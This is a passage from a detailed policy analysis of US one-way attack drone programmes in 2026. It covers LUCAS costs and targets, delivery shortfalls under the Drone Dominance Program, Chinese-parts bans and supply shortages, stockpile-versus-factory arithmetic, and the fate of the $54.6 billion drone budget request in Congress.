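This reverses the cost advantage that made the Shahed famous. It barely affects fast missiles, because a propeller-driven interceptor built to chase a Shahed cannot catch a Tomahawk. As cheap interceptors spread, slow drones will therefore lose value faster than cruise missiles, and part of the saving in the first table will disappear.

The attacker's remaining advantage is the choice of target. To have four interceptors for every drone in a raid of 284, a defender needs more than 1,100 within range of the target, along with radars or microphones to find the drones and crews on duty to fly the interceptors. Protecting a hundred sites that way would take over 110,000 interceptors. China could afford that, and perhaps Russia could too, but it would be much harder for a country under heavy air attack.

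American interceptors cost more than Ukrainian ones. A Merops interceptor costs $15,000, so if we again assume a 70% success rate, stopping a drone costs about $21,000 on average. That is still less than the cost of a Shahed or a fully armed LUCAS. The 24,000 counter-drone systems in the Middle East are meant to stop Iran's drones, and Iran, Russia or China could buy similar systems to stop America's.

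### Which targets a cheap drone can take over

LUCAS suits stationary targets that have little protection and lie within about 700 kilometres of a launch site. Army Recognition's *U.S. Central Command Deploys First Operational LUCAS Drone Unit* describes the warhead as fit for "soft and semi-hardened targets". Such targets include radars, antennas, parked aircraft, fuel tanks, ammunition stored in the open, drone assembly workshops and some command posts. Using a Tomahawk on one of them would often be wasteful, because most of its explosive would be unnecessary.

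The LUCAS drone's 40-pound warhead cannot destroy hardened targets. The United States dropped 14 of its 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs on Iran in June 2025, and no number of LUCAS drones could have replaced them.

Distance rules out many others. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, more than three times the range of a LUCAS. American forces would have to launch the drones from ships, the northern Philippines or Japan's southern islands, all within range of Chinese missiles. A Tomahawk could not reach Taiwan from Guam either, but the Navy can fire it from twice as far away as a LUCAS.

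The drone's slow speed makes moving targets hard to hit. A LUCAS needs more than three and a half hours to fly 500 kilometres. A warship travelling at 20 knots moves about 135 kilometres in that time, so a LUCAS that only flies to stored coordinates would miss it. The newest Tomahawks can take instructions by satellite and find a target while in flight, according to Navy Times.

The Army nevertheless wants to use it this way. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that Army units could launch the drones at enemy warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. For that, a LUCAS would need either a reliable data link over hundreds of kilometres or software that recognises a ship. Such software is under development. Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* describes plans to install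 Hivemind, a program that lets drones change their routes and coordinate with one another under a single operator. The added software and sensors will probably raise the price of a ship-hunting LUCAS above $55,000. It would not sink a large warship, but a few hits on the radars might leave the ship unable to fight.

The drone may be most useful alongside missiles against well-defended targets, even though its low success rate matters most there. Army Recognition describes a strike in which some drones act as decoys, others attack the radars that switch on to track them, and a third group reaches the launchers seconds later, when the defenders have used up their interceptors. A commander could put cruise missiles in that last group.

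An illustrative calculation shows how this could save money. If strong defences reduce a Tomahawk's chance of success to 50%, the formula calls for four missiles, at $10.4 million, for 90% confidence. If 20 drones costing $1.1 million in total distract the defenders enough to restore the chance to 80%, two missiles are enough and the strike costs $6.3 million, even if the drones destroy nothing. Iran fought in a similar way. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) found that Iran kept up the pressure on the Gulf states with cheap drones while saving its better missiles for selected targets.

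LUCAS competes with ordinary guided bombs as well as with the Tomahawk. Once American aircraft had suppressed Iran's air defences, they could fly close enough to drop such bombs, and within three weeks US forces were mainly using these much cheaper short-range weapons. CSIS calls the change a "munitions transition" and credits it with greatly lowering the daily cost of the war. A 500-pound bomb also does far more damage than a LUCAS. The drone is therefore most useful in the first days of a war, before aircraft can fly safely, or in a war in which they never can. Army and Marine units without aircraft of their own might also use it at other times.

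### Replacement, or both

The 90-day report on replaceable programmes required by President Trump's executive order was due on 4 September 2025. Senator Reed was still asking about it six months later, and no public copy has surfaced. Hegseth may have sent the White House a classified or internal version, but Reed's question suggests that his committee had not seen one. The report would be the most useful document in the debate because it would have to name the particular weapons that could be replaced.

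The budget is the best available evidence of what the Pentagon believes, and so far the Pentagon is buying both low-cost drones and expensive weapons. The administration asked Congress for $67.1 billion in extra defence money for fiscal 2026, partly to rebuild the stocks that the Iran war used up, according to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026). Hegseth also wants roughly $50 billion in new money for drones. Senator Roger Wicker, a strong supporter of the drone programmes, said in March that low-cost munitions should "complement our exquisite munitions".

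The Army plans to cut its purchases of older crewed helicopters. This could be the first real exchange of a conventional weapon for drones, though it is not clear that the Army planned the cuts to pay for drones, and a helicopter also carries troops and supplies, which a one-way attack drone can't do. Defense Daily reports that House members have asked how the cuts would affect manufacturers, and that Hegseth has told lawmakers the Pentagon is open to reviewing the cuts.

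A cheaper missile may be a more serious rival to the Tomahawk than any drone. The Pentagon plans to buy at least 10,000 lower-cost cruise missiles over three years, more than three times the prewar US stock of Tomahawks, according to the procurement newsletter *Low Cost Munitions, Higher Quantity Ships*. If such a missile keeps most of a Tomahawk's speed and a useful share of its warhead, cheap interceptor drones will not stop it, and it could attack many targets that are too tough for a LUCAS. Much would depend on the price. At a hypothetical price of $300,000, it would cost as much as five or six LUCAS drones, and a commander facing good defences might well prefer the missile.

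## Deliveries, parts and the gap to the announced numbers

On 25 August 2026, seven weeks before Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands", the Drone Dominance Program's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered. Other documented deliveries bring the total to about 15,000 one-way attack drones, fewer than Ukraine makes in a day. Most suppliers were late, probably because they could not buy enough parts that comply with American bans on Chinese components. The government is lending money and opening production lines to relieve the shortage, but much of that work will not be finished before 2027.

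### What the tracker showed

The tracker lists how many drones the Pentagon has ordered, how many each company has shipped and how many the military has inspected and accepted. In June the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). The companies had shipped 2,960, and the military had accepted 1,040 of those, all made by Neros.

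By 25 August, orders had risen to 22,320 drones and deliveries to 13,440, or 60%, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The winners were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, or by around the end of July. Three of the eleven companies had completed their orders: Neros (2,400 drones), Ukrainian Defense Drones (2,000) and Griffon Aerospace (1,920). Together they accounted for nearly half of all deliveries. Most of the others had delivered about half of their orders, and Perennial Autonomy, which had replaced third-placed Napatree, had delivered none.

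The military had not accepted all 11,440 of these drones. The tracker marked every drone from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI as "pending inspection". Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components, or that the delay was bureaucratic. Two of the three companies build Ukrainian designs, which might point to a problem with parts, but the third, ModalAI, is Californian.

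The tracker also showed fewer orders than officials claimed. Travis Metz, DIU's deputy director, said in June that "we have ordered 30,000" (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*), but the tracker listed 20,000 that month. Napatree's missing contract explains only a small part of the difference, since no company's first order exceeded 3,000. Officials may have been counting extra orders they had promised to companies that delivered early. Neros received one of these, for 2,000 drones, in August.

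Deliveries sped up over the summer to about 4,000 drones a month, and the remaining 8,880 may well have arrived since August. But the second round calls for 60,000 drones in five months, or 12,000 a month. The Pentagon chose that round's winners before the first round's companies had caught up on deliveries, although the Department of War's website had defined each phase as ending with "completed delivery".

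### Orders and deliveries across the services

The services and other Pentagon offices also buy attack drones, though they publish less about them. The table lists the purchases with some public record.

| Purchase | Ordered or planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first round | 22,320 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, second round | about 60,000 | due by about February 2027 |
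| One-way attack drones for Central Command | number not given | more than 1,300 by 4 November 2026 |
| Army FPV drones (Purpose Built Attritable System) | number not given | Neros had completed its order by March 2026 |
| Perennial's contract with the counter-drone task force | up to $500 million | "considerable numbers" |
| Army order for Griffon's Outlaw Gen 3 | $68 million | due by the end of March 2027 |

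The Central Command figure comes from the release that Seapower reprinted, and the plan for the second round comes from Harper. Breaking Defense reports the Griffon order, and Inside Unmanned Systems describes the Army's FPV purchase and the Perennial contract.

Of the purchases without a published quantity, only Perennial's contract looks large enough to change the total much. At $5,000 each, $500 million would buy 100,000 drones. But that sum is a ceiling, the Pentagon can order any amount up to it, and the contract also covers interceptors. The Outlaw order adds less to the total than its price suggests. An earlier version of that aircraft has a 16-foot wingspan, and Griffon markets it for reconnaissance, so the Army may not be buying it as an attack drone.

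Oliverio describes the current stock of autonomous weapons as "thousands of units", which fits this record. The Pentagon may also have bought some in secret, but it has good reason to publicise large deliveries of cheap drones, and it announced the 1,300 for Central Command even during a war.

If Hegseth meant calendar year 2026, he will almost certainly miss his target. If the first round is complete by 31 December and the second round's companies deliver half of their drones on time, the documented total, including the 1,300 for Central Command, would be about 54,000. That is 146,000 short of 200,000, the minimum for "hundreds of thousands". If the second round goes as slowly as the first, which had shipped 15% of its drones after about three months, the total would be about 33,000 and the shortfall 167,000.

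The deadline is 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. By then the first two rounds should be complete, bringing the documented total to about 84,000 drones, and the Pentagon would need another 116,000 to reach 200,000. Most of those would have to come from the third round, in spring 2027. In the first round, companies had delivered 60% of the order after five months. At that rate, the Pentagon would have to order more than 190,000 drones to receive 116,000 in time, over three times as many as in the second round. Deliveries could be faster if companies learn from their delays, but the Pentagon is still unlikely to reach 200,000 by the deadline without large purchases that are not yet public.

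The military could meet a smaller promise. In December 2025, Hegseth said it would deliver "tens of thousands of small drones to our force in 2026", the U.S. Army reported. The total was already above 13,000 in August, and even slow deliveries in the second round should take it past 20,000 by the end of the year.

His July 2025 order called for every squad to have small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026. Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that the first deliveries would go to "roughly 17 different military units", mainly for training. Given these numbers, the Pentagon very probably missed the 30 September deadline.

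### Why Chinese parts are off limits

China holds more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, according to Senator Roger Wicker. That figure covers finished aircraft, but most of the world's supply of cheap drone parts developed around the same factories. Senator Jack Reed said at the March hearing that China also dominates components such as motors and batteries.

Congress has restricted both drones and parts. The American Security Drone Act prohibits the government from buying drones from certain foreign entities. Section 1709 of the 2025 defence policy act in effect stopped the leading Chinese manufacturers, including DJI, from selling new products in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission put it into force just before Christmas 2025.

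The defence policy acts also list about seven critical components of military drones that may not come from China or other covered countries. Owen West, who runs DIU, conceded that many of the smaller parts inside those components still come from China. A company can therefore comply with the law and still depend on Chinese suppliers.

The Pentagon is now setting stricter limits than the law requires. Metz said the second round would allow no Chinese batteries or motors, and West wants the drones to be entirely American or allied by late 2027. The companies therefore have to fill a larger order under a stricter rule, which could make the shortage worse before it gets better.

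The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's contracts, keeps the "Blue List" of approved drones and components. West said that to check where parts come from, its inspectors have to take drones apart, trace the subcomponents and examine who finances the manufacturer. Scott complained that companies on the list often still have ties to Chinese owners. In *Army-made motors power historic ‘Game of Drones’ flight* (Kaneshiro, 2026), Dustin Thomas, an Air Force colonel at the agency, explains that it now concentrates on approving components. Once a motor is on the list, inspectors do not have to check it again for each new drone that uses it, which should help companies that change their designs often.

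The usual argument for the bans is that Chinese drones could send data to China or contain hidden weaknesses. Thomas gives a better reason for a military buyer: an adversary can stop making a part. In a war over Taiwan, China would presumably stop selling motors to American weapons makers on the first day, and a factory that relies on those motors could not replace the drones troops had used.

### The parts in short supply

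Inside Unmanned Systems calls the component shortage the "likely culprit" for the late deliveries. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Three companies finished under the same rules, so some were able to get compliant parts. Neros had specialised early in mass production and may have been ahead of the others in the queue for parts. For a company without that head start, a shortage of one part, such as the speed controllers a drone needs to fly, is enough to stop production.

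An ordinary FPV drone has four brushless motors. Electronics switch current from coil to coil in each motor, and the moving magnetic field turns a ring of permanent magnets attached to the propeller. The second round's 60,000 drones would need about 240,000 motors if all were quadcopters, and a million drones would need 4 million.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the March hearing that ePropelled, in Laconia, New Hampshire, was the only American company making drone propulsion motors. Shaheen represents New Hampshire and was asking for federal investment in such companies, but Metz did not dispute her claim. He said that ePropelled already supplied several of the competing drone companies. When asked whether the company could make motors at scale, he answered, "No, but they will." Senator Ted Budd had also heard from chief executives who could not find enough brushless motors outside China.

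On 30 June the Army opened a second American source of motors, an assembly line at Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania. *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives* (Weinschenk, 2026) gives its capacity as "upwards of 500,000 motors annually", enough for about 125,000 quadcopters. Two of the first motors off the line powered a 3D-printed drone that flew for more than eight and a half hours in July, an endurance record for its class. The flight is good evidence that the motors work, but it doesn't show how fast the depot can make them.

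The motors also need neodymium magnets, and China has restricted exports of the rare earths that go into them. Demarest (2026) reported in *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* that Vulcan Elements, an American start-up, will supply magnets for the Army's drone motors. The company is still building its large factory in North Carolina. Its chief executive says it won the work because its supply chain is "decoupled" from China.

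**Batteries.** The ban on Chinese batteries applies to the second round, which the Pentagon planned to order in September 2026. The supplier Global Ordnance and the battery maker Sparkz aim to begin producing drone packs in the United States in 2027, according to *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027* (Singsit, 2026). That will be too late for much of the second round. The Army makes some batteries at Red River Army Depot in Texas. Companies can also buy from allied countries, which the ban does not cover, but they will be competing with one another for that supply.

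Inside Unmanned Systems lists electronic speed controllers among the scarce parts. A speed controller sits between the battery and a motor and times the switching of the current, which sets how fast the propeller turns. A quadcopter adjusts the speeds of its four motors many times a second to stay level. Tobyhanna produces circuit cards, the boards from which such controllers are made, and could help with the shortage.

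**Chips.** A drone needs processors for its flight controller and, if it has software to recognise targets, a more powerful one for the camera image. Chips and navigation systems are on the same list of shortages. Circuit boards are assembled in Pennsylvania, but none of the Army depots that Kaneshiro describes makes chips. The Army's own factories do less to ease the shortage of chips than that of any other component except sensors.

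**Sensors.** Budd's chief executives had the same trouble finding infrared cameras, which a pilot needs to fly at night. The second round requires night vision on a fifth of its drones, which means about 12,000 cameras. The Army plans to make most drone parts itself, but not cameras or other sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Manufacture Own Small, Cheap Drones To Meet Expanding Needs*. Private companies will therefore have to supply them.

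### Orders first, factories later

Reed asked in March whether the Pentagon was "building genuine industrial capacity" or creating demand that would outstrip supply. By August, the Pentagon had created more demand for compliant parts than suppliers could meet, partly on purpose. West told the senators that the first large order would "stress our domestic supply chain" and so show where the government should lend money. Inside Unmanned Systems also describes the shortage as an intended effect of the contracts.

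This is a reasonable way to find the bottlenecks, because a part maker will not expand for customers who might never appear. Metz said that ePropelled could use its new orders to raise capital. But the drones arrive late while the factories grow, so officials who expect this delay should not promise large numbers in the same period. Wicker said the steady demand must continue "for quite a few years", but the programme has only two rounds left, and a motor maker needs longer than that to recover the cost of its machines.

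The Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies important to defence, has offered the largest sums. Inside Unmanned Systems reports an $800 million loan to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to mass-produce parts including propulsion, power and vision systems. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* gives the amount as $820 million. The company still has to meet conditions to secure the money. It also makes drones and competed in the first round, but won no order, although evaluators rated its production capacity well. It may now sell parts to the companies that did win orders.

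Vulcan received a $620 million loan from the same office in late 2025. ProPublica reported that the White House had intervened to make the loan possible, as Demarest recounts, and two House committees have sent the company inquiries. Vulcan says it did not ask its investors to facilitate the loan. The Pentagon's loans to the two suppliers total about $1.4 billion, more than it is spending on the drones through the entire Drone Dominance Program. This gives some idea of how far American industry has to catch up. Both companies will need customers long after 2027 to repay the loans.

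### SkyFoundry

The Army's answer to the shortage is SkyFoundry, a plan to make small drones and parts in government depots and arsenals. These sites once produced tank parts and artillery shells (Judson, 2025, *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part*). The first target was 10,000 drones a month by the end of fiscal 2026, without new military construction (Schere, 2025, *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON*).

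Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois makes drone frames, Red River makes batteries, and Tobyhanna makes motors and circuit cards. Tobyhanna has also agreed to share its facilities with Darkhive, a private company, to make parts faster (U.S. Army, *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*).

The motor line's capacity works out to enough motors for about 10,400 quadcopters a month, almost exactly the original target. But the line opened only three months before the deadline, and neither Weinschenk nor Kaneshiro reports how many finished drones SkyFoundry makes. Opening-day capacity is also a poor guide to output, because new workers need time to learn and the line needs magnets from a supplier whose main factory is unfinished.

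SkyFoundry matters a great deal for Hegseth's promise. If the depots had reached 10,000 drones a month on 1 October 2026, they would make 120,000 by the end of the fiscal year, just enough to close the gap of 116,000. But the total would have to consist entirely of complete one-way attack drones, with no parts that private companies put into drones the Pentagon already counts. Since the Army now says it wants to sell components to industry, some double counting seems likely. The depots may be more useful supplying motors to all drone makers than making drones themselves.

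Congress also created a working group on the small-drone industrial base in section 914 of the 2026 defence policy act. The deputy defence secretary chairs it, and Major General Steven Marks, then head of DAWG, was its director. Its members come from DIU, the Office of Strategic Capital and other offices that deal with industry. Marks told Reed that the group's report would reach the defence committees by 1 April 2026. The report would be useful if it included how many compliant motors, batteries and cameras American and allied factories can make each month, because drone targets are hard to assess without those numbers.

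### The Army's million drones

The Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year in November 2025, when Daniel Driscoll, then its secretary, set a goal of at least a million within two to three years. Reaching that goal in three years would take an average of about 333,000 a year, nearly seven times the 2025 rate, and reaching it in two would take 500,000 a year, or ten times that rate.

TWZ's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028* notes that the goal covers drones of all types, though Driscoll was talking mainly about small armed ones. He wanted the Army to treat these as expendable ammunition. He also preferred manufacturers with civilian customers, such as delivery companies, over traditional defence firms. A factory with civilian customers can stay open when military orders fall, but Chinese companies have taken most of that civilian market, so there are very few such manufacturers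 yet. The ban on new Chinese models may help them grow.

A year later, Driscoll's goal of a million drones for the Army remains far ahead of the documented purchases. The Drone Dominance Program is meant to buy about 200,000 by January 2028, some of them for the Marines and special operations forces. SkyFoundry would add 250,000 if it ran at its first target from October 2026 until November 2028. Even if the Army received all 450,000, it would have less than half of the million. Senator Mazie Hirono still referred to the goal in March, and Hegseth's talk of "millions" goes beyond it, but Driscoll has left the Army.

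Driscoll's second prediction may matter more. He said that within one or two years the Army would have a supply chain it could activate in a conflict to "manufacture however many drones we would need". When the first year ended in November 2026, companies that were late with 22,320 drones could not have raised production to anything like Ukraine's output. The second year ends in November 2027.

### Stockpiles or factories

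Hirono asked Metz where the Pentagon would store 300,000 drones and whether they would become obsolete. Metz answered that troops would use up most of them in training within months, which does not explain what troops would fight with if a war started next year.

The first argument for a stockpile is that a war over Taiwan might be decided in weeks, before any factory could expand. The enemy could also attack shipping or cut off parts, and an American force in the western Pacific can use only what is already nearby. Wicker's call to rebuild the "American arsenal" reflects this concern. The United States ran short of Tomahawks after the Iran war because it neither had enough in stock nor could produce them quickly.

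The case against it is that small drones become obsolete quickly. In Ukraine, changes in jamming have repeatedly forced designers to change their radios, and fibre-optic cable became important within about two years. A warehouse of 300,000 radio-controlled drones could lose much of its value even if every drone still worked. Storage also costs money, because batteries deteriorate and live munitions need guarded magazines. Hirono said that storage, maintenance, training and other support make up about 70% of a typical weapon's lifetime cost. The share should be lower for a disposable drone, though it won't be zero.

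Paying for factories avoids much of this waste, because a company can build the newest design when war comes. But somebody has to pay for idle machines and keep trained workers available, and parts suppliers have to expand as fast as the drone makers. Congress also tends to fund weapons more readily than unused capacity.

The two options can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose that troops use u drones a month from the first day of a war, that factories begin at p a month, and that output rises steadily until it equals u after r months. Troops use u × r drones in that time. Factories make the average of p and u each month, or r × (p + u) / 2 in total. The stockpile has to cover the difference:

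S = r × (u − p) / 2

Ukraine used about 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and American companies delivered about 4,000 a month over the summer of 2026. Using those numbers:

| Months for factories to reach 200,000 a month | Stockpile needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 294,000 |
| 6 | 588,000 |
| 12 | about 1.2 million |

Hegseth's 300,000 drones would therefore be about the right stockpile for a war on Ukraine's scale if industry could expand production fiftyfold in three months, which it currently cannot. American troops would probably use fewer drones than Ukraine because they have far more aircraft and artillery. If they used half as many, they would need a stockpile about half as large.

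In this example, each month cut from the expansion time lets the Pentagon store 98,000 fewer drones. At the second round's average of nearly $6,000 per drone, munitions included, those drones would cost about $580 million. If drones become obsolete every two years, the saving is about $290 million a year. The Pentagon could therefore spend a good deal on spare motor lines and trained workers before a stockpile became cheaper.

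The formula assumes that factories can expand smoothly, which a shortage of one component would prevent. This is a strong argument for stockpiling parts. Motors, magnets and frames change slowly and keep well, but radios and software quickly go out of date. A company with a year's supply of motors could add the latest radio and ship an up-to-date drone even if China had stopped all exports. For this to work, the drones would need to be "almost modular", as Senator Mike Rounds put it at the hearing, so that a new radio or camera fits without a redesign.

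Training can also keep a stockpile fresh. If troops used 300,000 drones a year in exercises, which is in line with Metz's estimate, and always flew the oldest first, the Pentagon could keep 150,000 in reserve, none more than about six months old. Replacing the drones used would keep factories making 25,000 a month, so production would already be much higher when a war began. At the second round's average price of $4,000, excluding munitions, the drones would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than the Drone Dominance Program's whole two-year budget.

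For small drones, the better choice is a modest reserve that is constantly used in training and replaced, backed by a large stock of parts and factories that can expand production. A larger stockpile makes more sense for drones like LUCAS. They fly to stored coordinates and depend less on a radio link to a pilot, so they should become outdated more slowly. They are also most useful in the first days of a war, before factories could make more.

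## The $54.6 billion request and Congress

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for DAWG, which had received $225.9 million the year before. It requested nearly all of this as a single payment, although a drone reserve needs money every year as troops use up drones and replace them. The payment is in a bill that Congress had not passed by late November 2026 and probably won't. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. Senate appropriators have since proposed adding $3 billion, so DAWG will probably get less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted.

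### Three totals for one request

Officials and reporters have put the drone request at $53.6 billion, $54.6 billion and "more than $70 billion". The highest and lowest figures come from an April briefing by Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. A budget document on research programmes lists $54.6 billion for DAWG.

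Defense One reports that $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget and that the rest depended on reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Subtracting that $1 billion from $54.6 billion leaves $53.6 billion, so the lower figure is very probably the reconciliation part alone. A Pentagon official made this less clear by telling Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", perhaps leaving out the $1 billion in the regular budget.

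Hurst reached the highest figure, $74.6 billion, by adding $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The previous year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, a total of $16.5 billion.

DAWG would have spent only part of its $54.6 billion itself. Hurst called the group a "pathfinder" that tests technology with companies, and said the services would carry out many of the programmes.

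### What the request would pay for

The most detailed public breakdown is Oliverio's, which divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

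Contested logistics means getting supplies to troops while an enemy attacks the routes. Collaborative autonomy is presumably the software that lets drones work together, which Replicator struggled to find.

The request has no separate line for one-way attack drones. Most of the money for them must be in the first row, which makes $16.9 billion, less than a third of the "drone" request, a rough upper limit. The real figure is probably well below that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the autonomous systems in the reconciliation package included mine detection and vessels like those of Saronic, a maker of uncrewed boats.

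Spending on counter-drone systems is also unclear. Oliverio lists $14.4 billion for them within the $53.6 billion, but Hurst mentioned counter-drone technology as part of the separate $21 billion. Either the Pentagon wanted money for defences in both amounts, or officials have divided the same total in two ways.

The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the request covered training and upkeep, but the breakdown shows neither. Some of the money is probably in the $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, and some may be in the purchase prices, since the Drone Dominance Program's prices include spare parts and training sessions. If all $4.3 billion went to support the new systems, it would equal about a quarter of what the Pentagon planned to spend buying them. That might be enough for disposable drones, but boats and reusable aircraft need crews and repairs for years.

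None of the money is for factories. Hurst said all of the $70 billion would go into existing systems and technologies and that support for industry was "entirely separate". The request would therefore increase demand for compliant motors and batteries without directly paying anyone to make more of them.

### The $50 billion Hegseth asked for in October

At the panel on 14 October, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous systems. IANS described this as additional to the 2027 request. Oliverio also called it separate, but cautioned that the budget request does not make clear whether the two are the same money.

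The "roughly $50 billion" is almost certainly the $53.6 billion for drones that the April request had already placed in reconciliation, rounded down. The overall package has not grown. In April the Pentagon wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, and *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that Hegseth was still asking for "$350 billion at a minimum" four weeks after the panel. Another $50 billion for drones would have raised the total to $400 billion. "At a minimum" leaves a little room for doubt, but no second drone request has surfaced.

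The confusion probably comes from the phrase "2027 budget request", which can mean either the $1.15 trillion regular budget or the full $1.5 trillion including reconciliation. Hegseth's $50 billion is outside the regular budget but included in the $1.5 trillion. Adding it to the $53.6 billion counts the same drones twice.

### Why reconciliation was a gamble

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A reconciliation bill avoids that requirement, but both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution telling their committees to write it. Republicans could therefore pass the $350 billion without any Democratic votes, provided they lost no more than three of their own senators. But Republicans have not managed to agree among themselves, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026).

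The request first ran into trouble within weeks. Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, reports that Senator Lindsey Graham, then chair of the Budget Committee, left extra defence spending out of a reconciliation bill released on 21 April. Republican leaders used that bill to fund immigration enforcement, so the Pentagon's money had to come from a later bill.

On 9 June Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the defence appropriations subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be another reconciliation bill". *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reports that Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the full Appropriations Committee, agreed. Appropriators do not run the reconciliation process, but both chairs had now said publicly that they did not expect the money to come.

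President Trump responded by telling Republicans to pass the package at once. On 22 July the House voted 216 to 214 to adopt a budget resolution for a $95 billion package focused mostly on the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026). Mesa puts the defence share at $60 billion, only slightly more than the drone request alone, and the war had priority for that money. In August Senate Republicans postponed their own resolution until the autumn, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026), and they did not vote on one before the elections.

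### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, so Republicans can use reconciliation only during the "lame-duck" session, the last weeks of the old Congress. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was likely no longer an option. He added that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, which is less than the regular budget request even before the $350 billion is added.

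Trump and Hegseth pressed for the money again in the week after the elections. Senate Republicans promised in a joint statement to make every effort to pass the bill, but their leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*. Rand Paul called the bill "tone-deaf" and said he would oppose it. Josh Hawley said he couldn't imagine why Republicans would do it.

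Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that he thought any surviving bill would have to be smaller and address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. So even if Republicans eventually passed a bill, the drone programmes would probably get little from it.

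### What the regular bills provide

The Pentagon's regular funding comes from a yearly appropriations act. House appropriators released their version, worth about $1 trillion, on 10 June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a final act, and as of 28 October Congress still had to fund the Pentagon (Daniels, 2026, *FY 2027 Defense Funding*). A continuing resolution would generally hold DAWG to its 2026 rate of $225.9 million a year, or 0.4% of the request.

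Senate appropriators published their bill in mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises its $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, which includes:

- an additional $3 billion for DAWG, to build more of its work into the regular budget
- an additional $2 billion for the counter-drone task force

If the $1 billion in the original regular request also survives, DAWG would have about $4 billion, nearly 18 times what it got in 2026 but far less than the $54.6 billion requested. However, the committee spread the new money across the services, much as Senate appropriators wanted with Replicator, so no single office would control the spending.

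The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion in all from the reconciliation request into its regular bill, without raising the bill's total. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.703 billion, about $25 million below the request for the same accounts. The senators must therefore have cut roughly as much from other parts of the regular request as they added, and defenders of those programmes may try to get the money back. The bill was still a committee proposal, and the House and Senate would have to agree on a common text before any of the money reached DAWG.

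The annual defence authorization act sets policy and recommends spending levels but does not provide the money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June after arguments over the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In July nearly every Senate Democrat voted against advancing the Senate's version, which left it short of 60 votes. Mesa reports that Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said he could not support a bill enabling a war that Congress had never authorised. His objection was not about drones, but a delay to the act could still affect the drone plan because AutoWarCom also needs legislation.

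### The argument over one-time money

The Pentagon has a serious case for money it can spend over several years. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs resources for the Joint Staff, told reporters that drones change "in terms of weeks", so the military should not choose one model and buy it indefinitely. That was his reason for requesting research funds, which the Pentagon can also use to buy equipment in small batches.

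DAWG would have up to five years to spend the reconciliation money but could spend it within two if needed, according to Task & Purpose. It would buy, train and maintain most heavily in the first years and then scale back, to keep production lines open without making too many drones. An office with a one-year deadline loses any money it has not committed by the end of the year, so it may buy an outdated model to avoid that loss. Defense One adds that DAWG does not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to commit $54.6 billion in twelve months.

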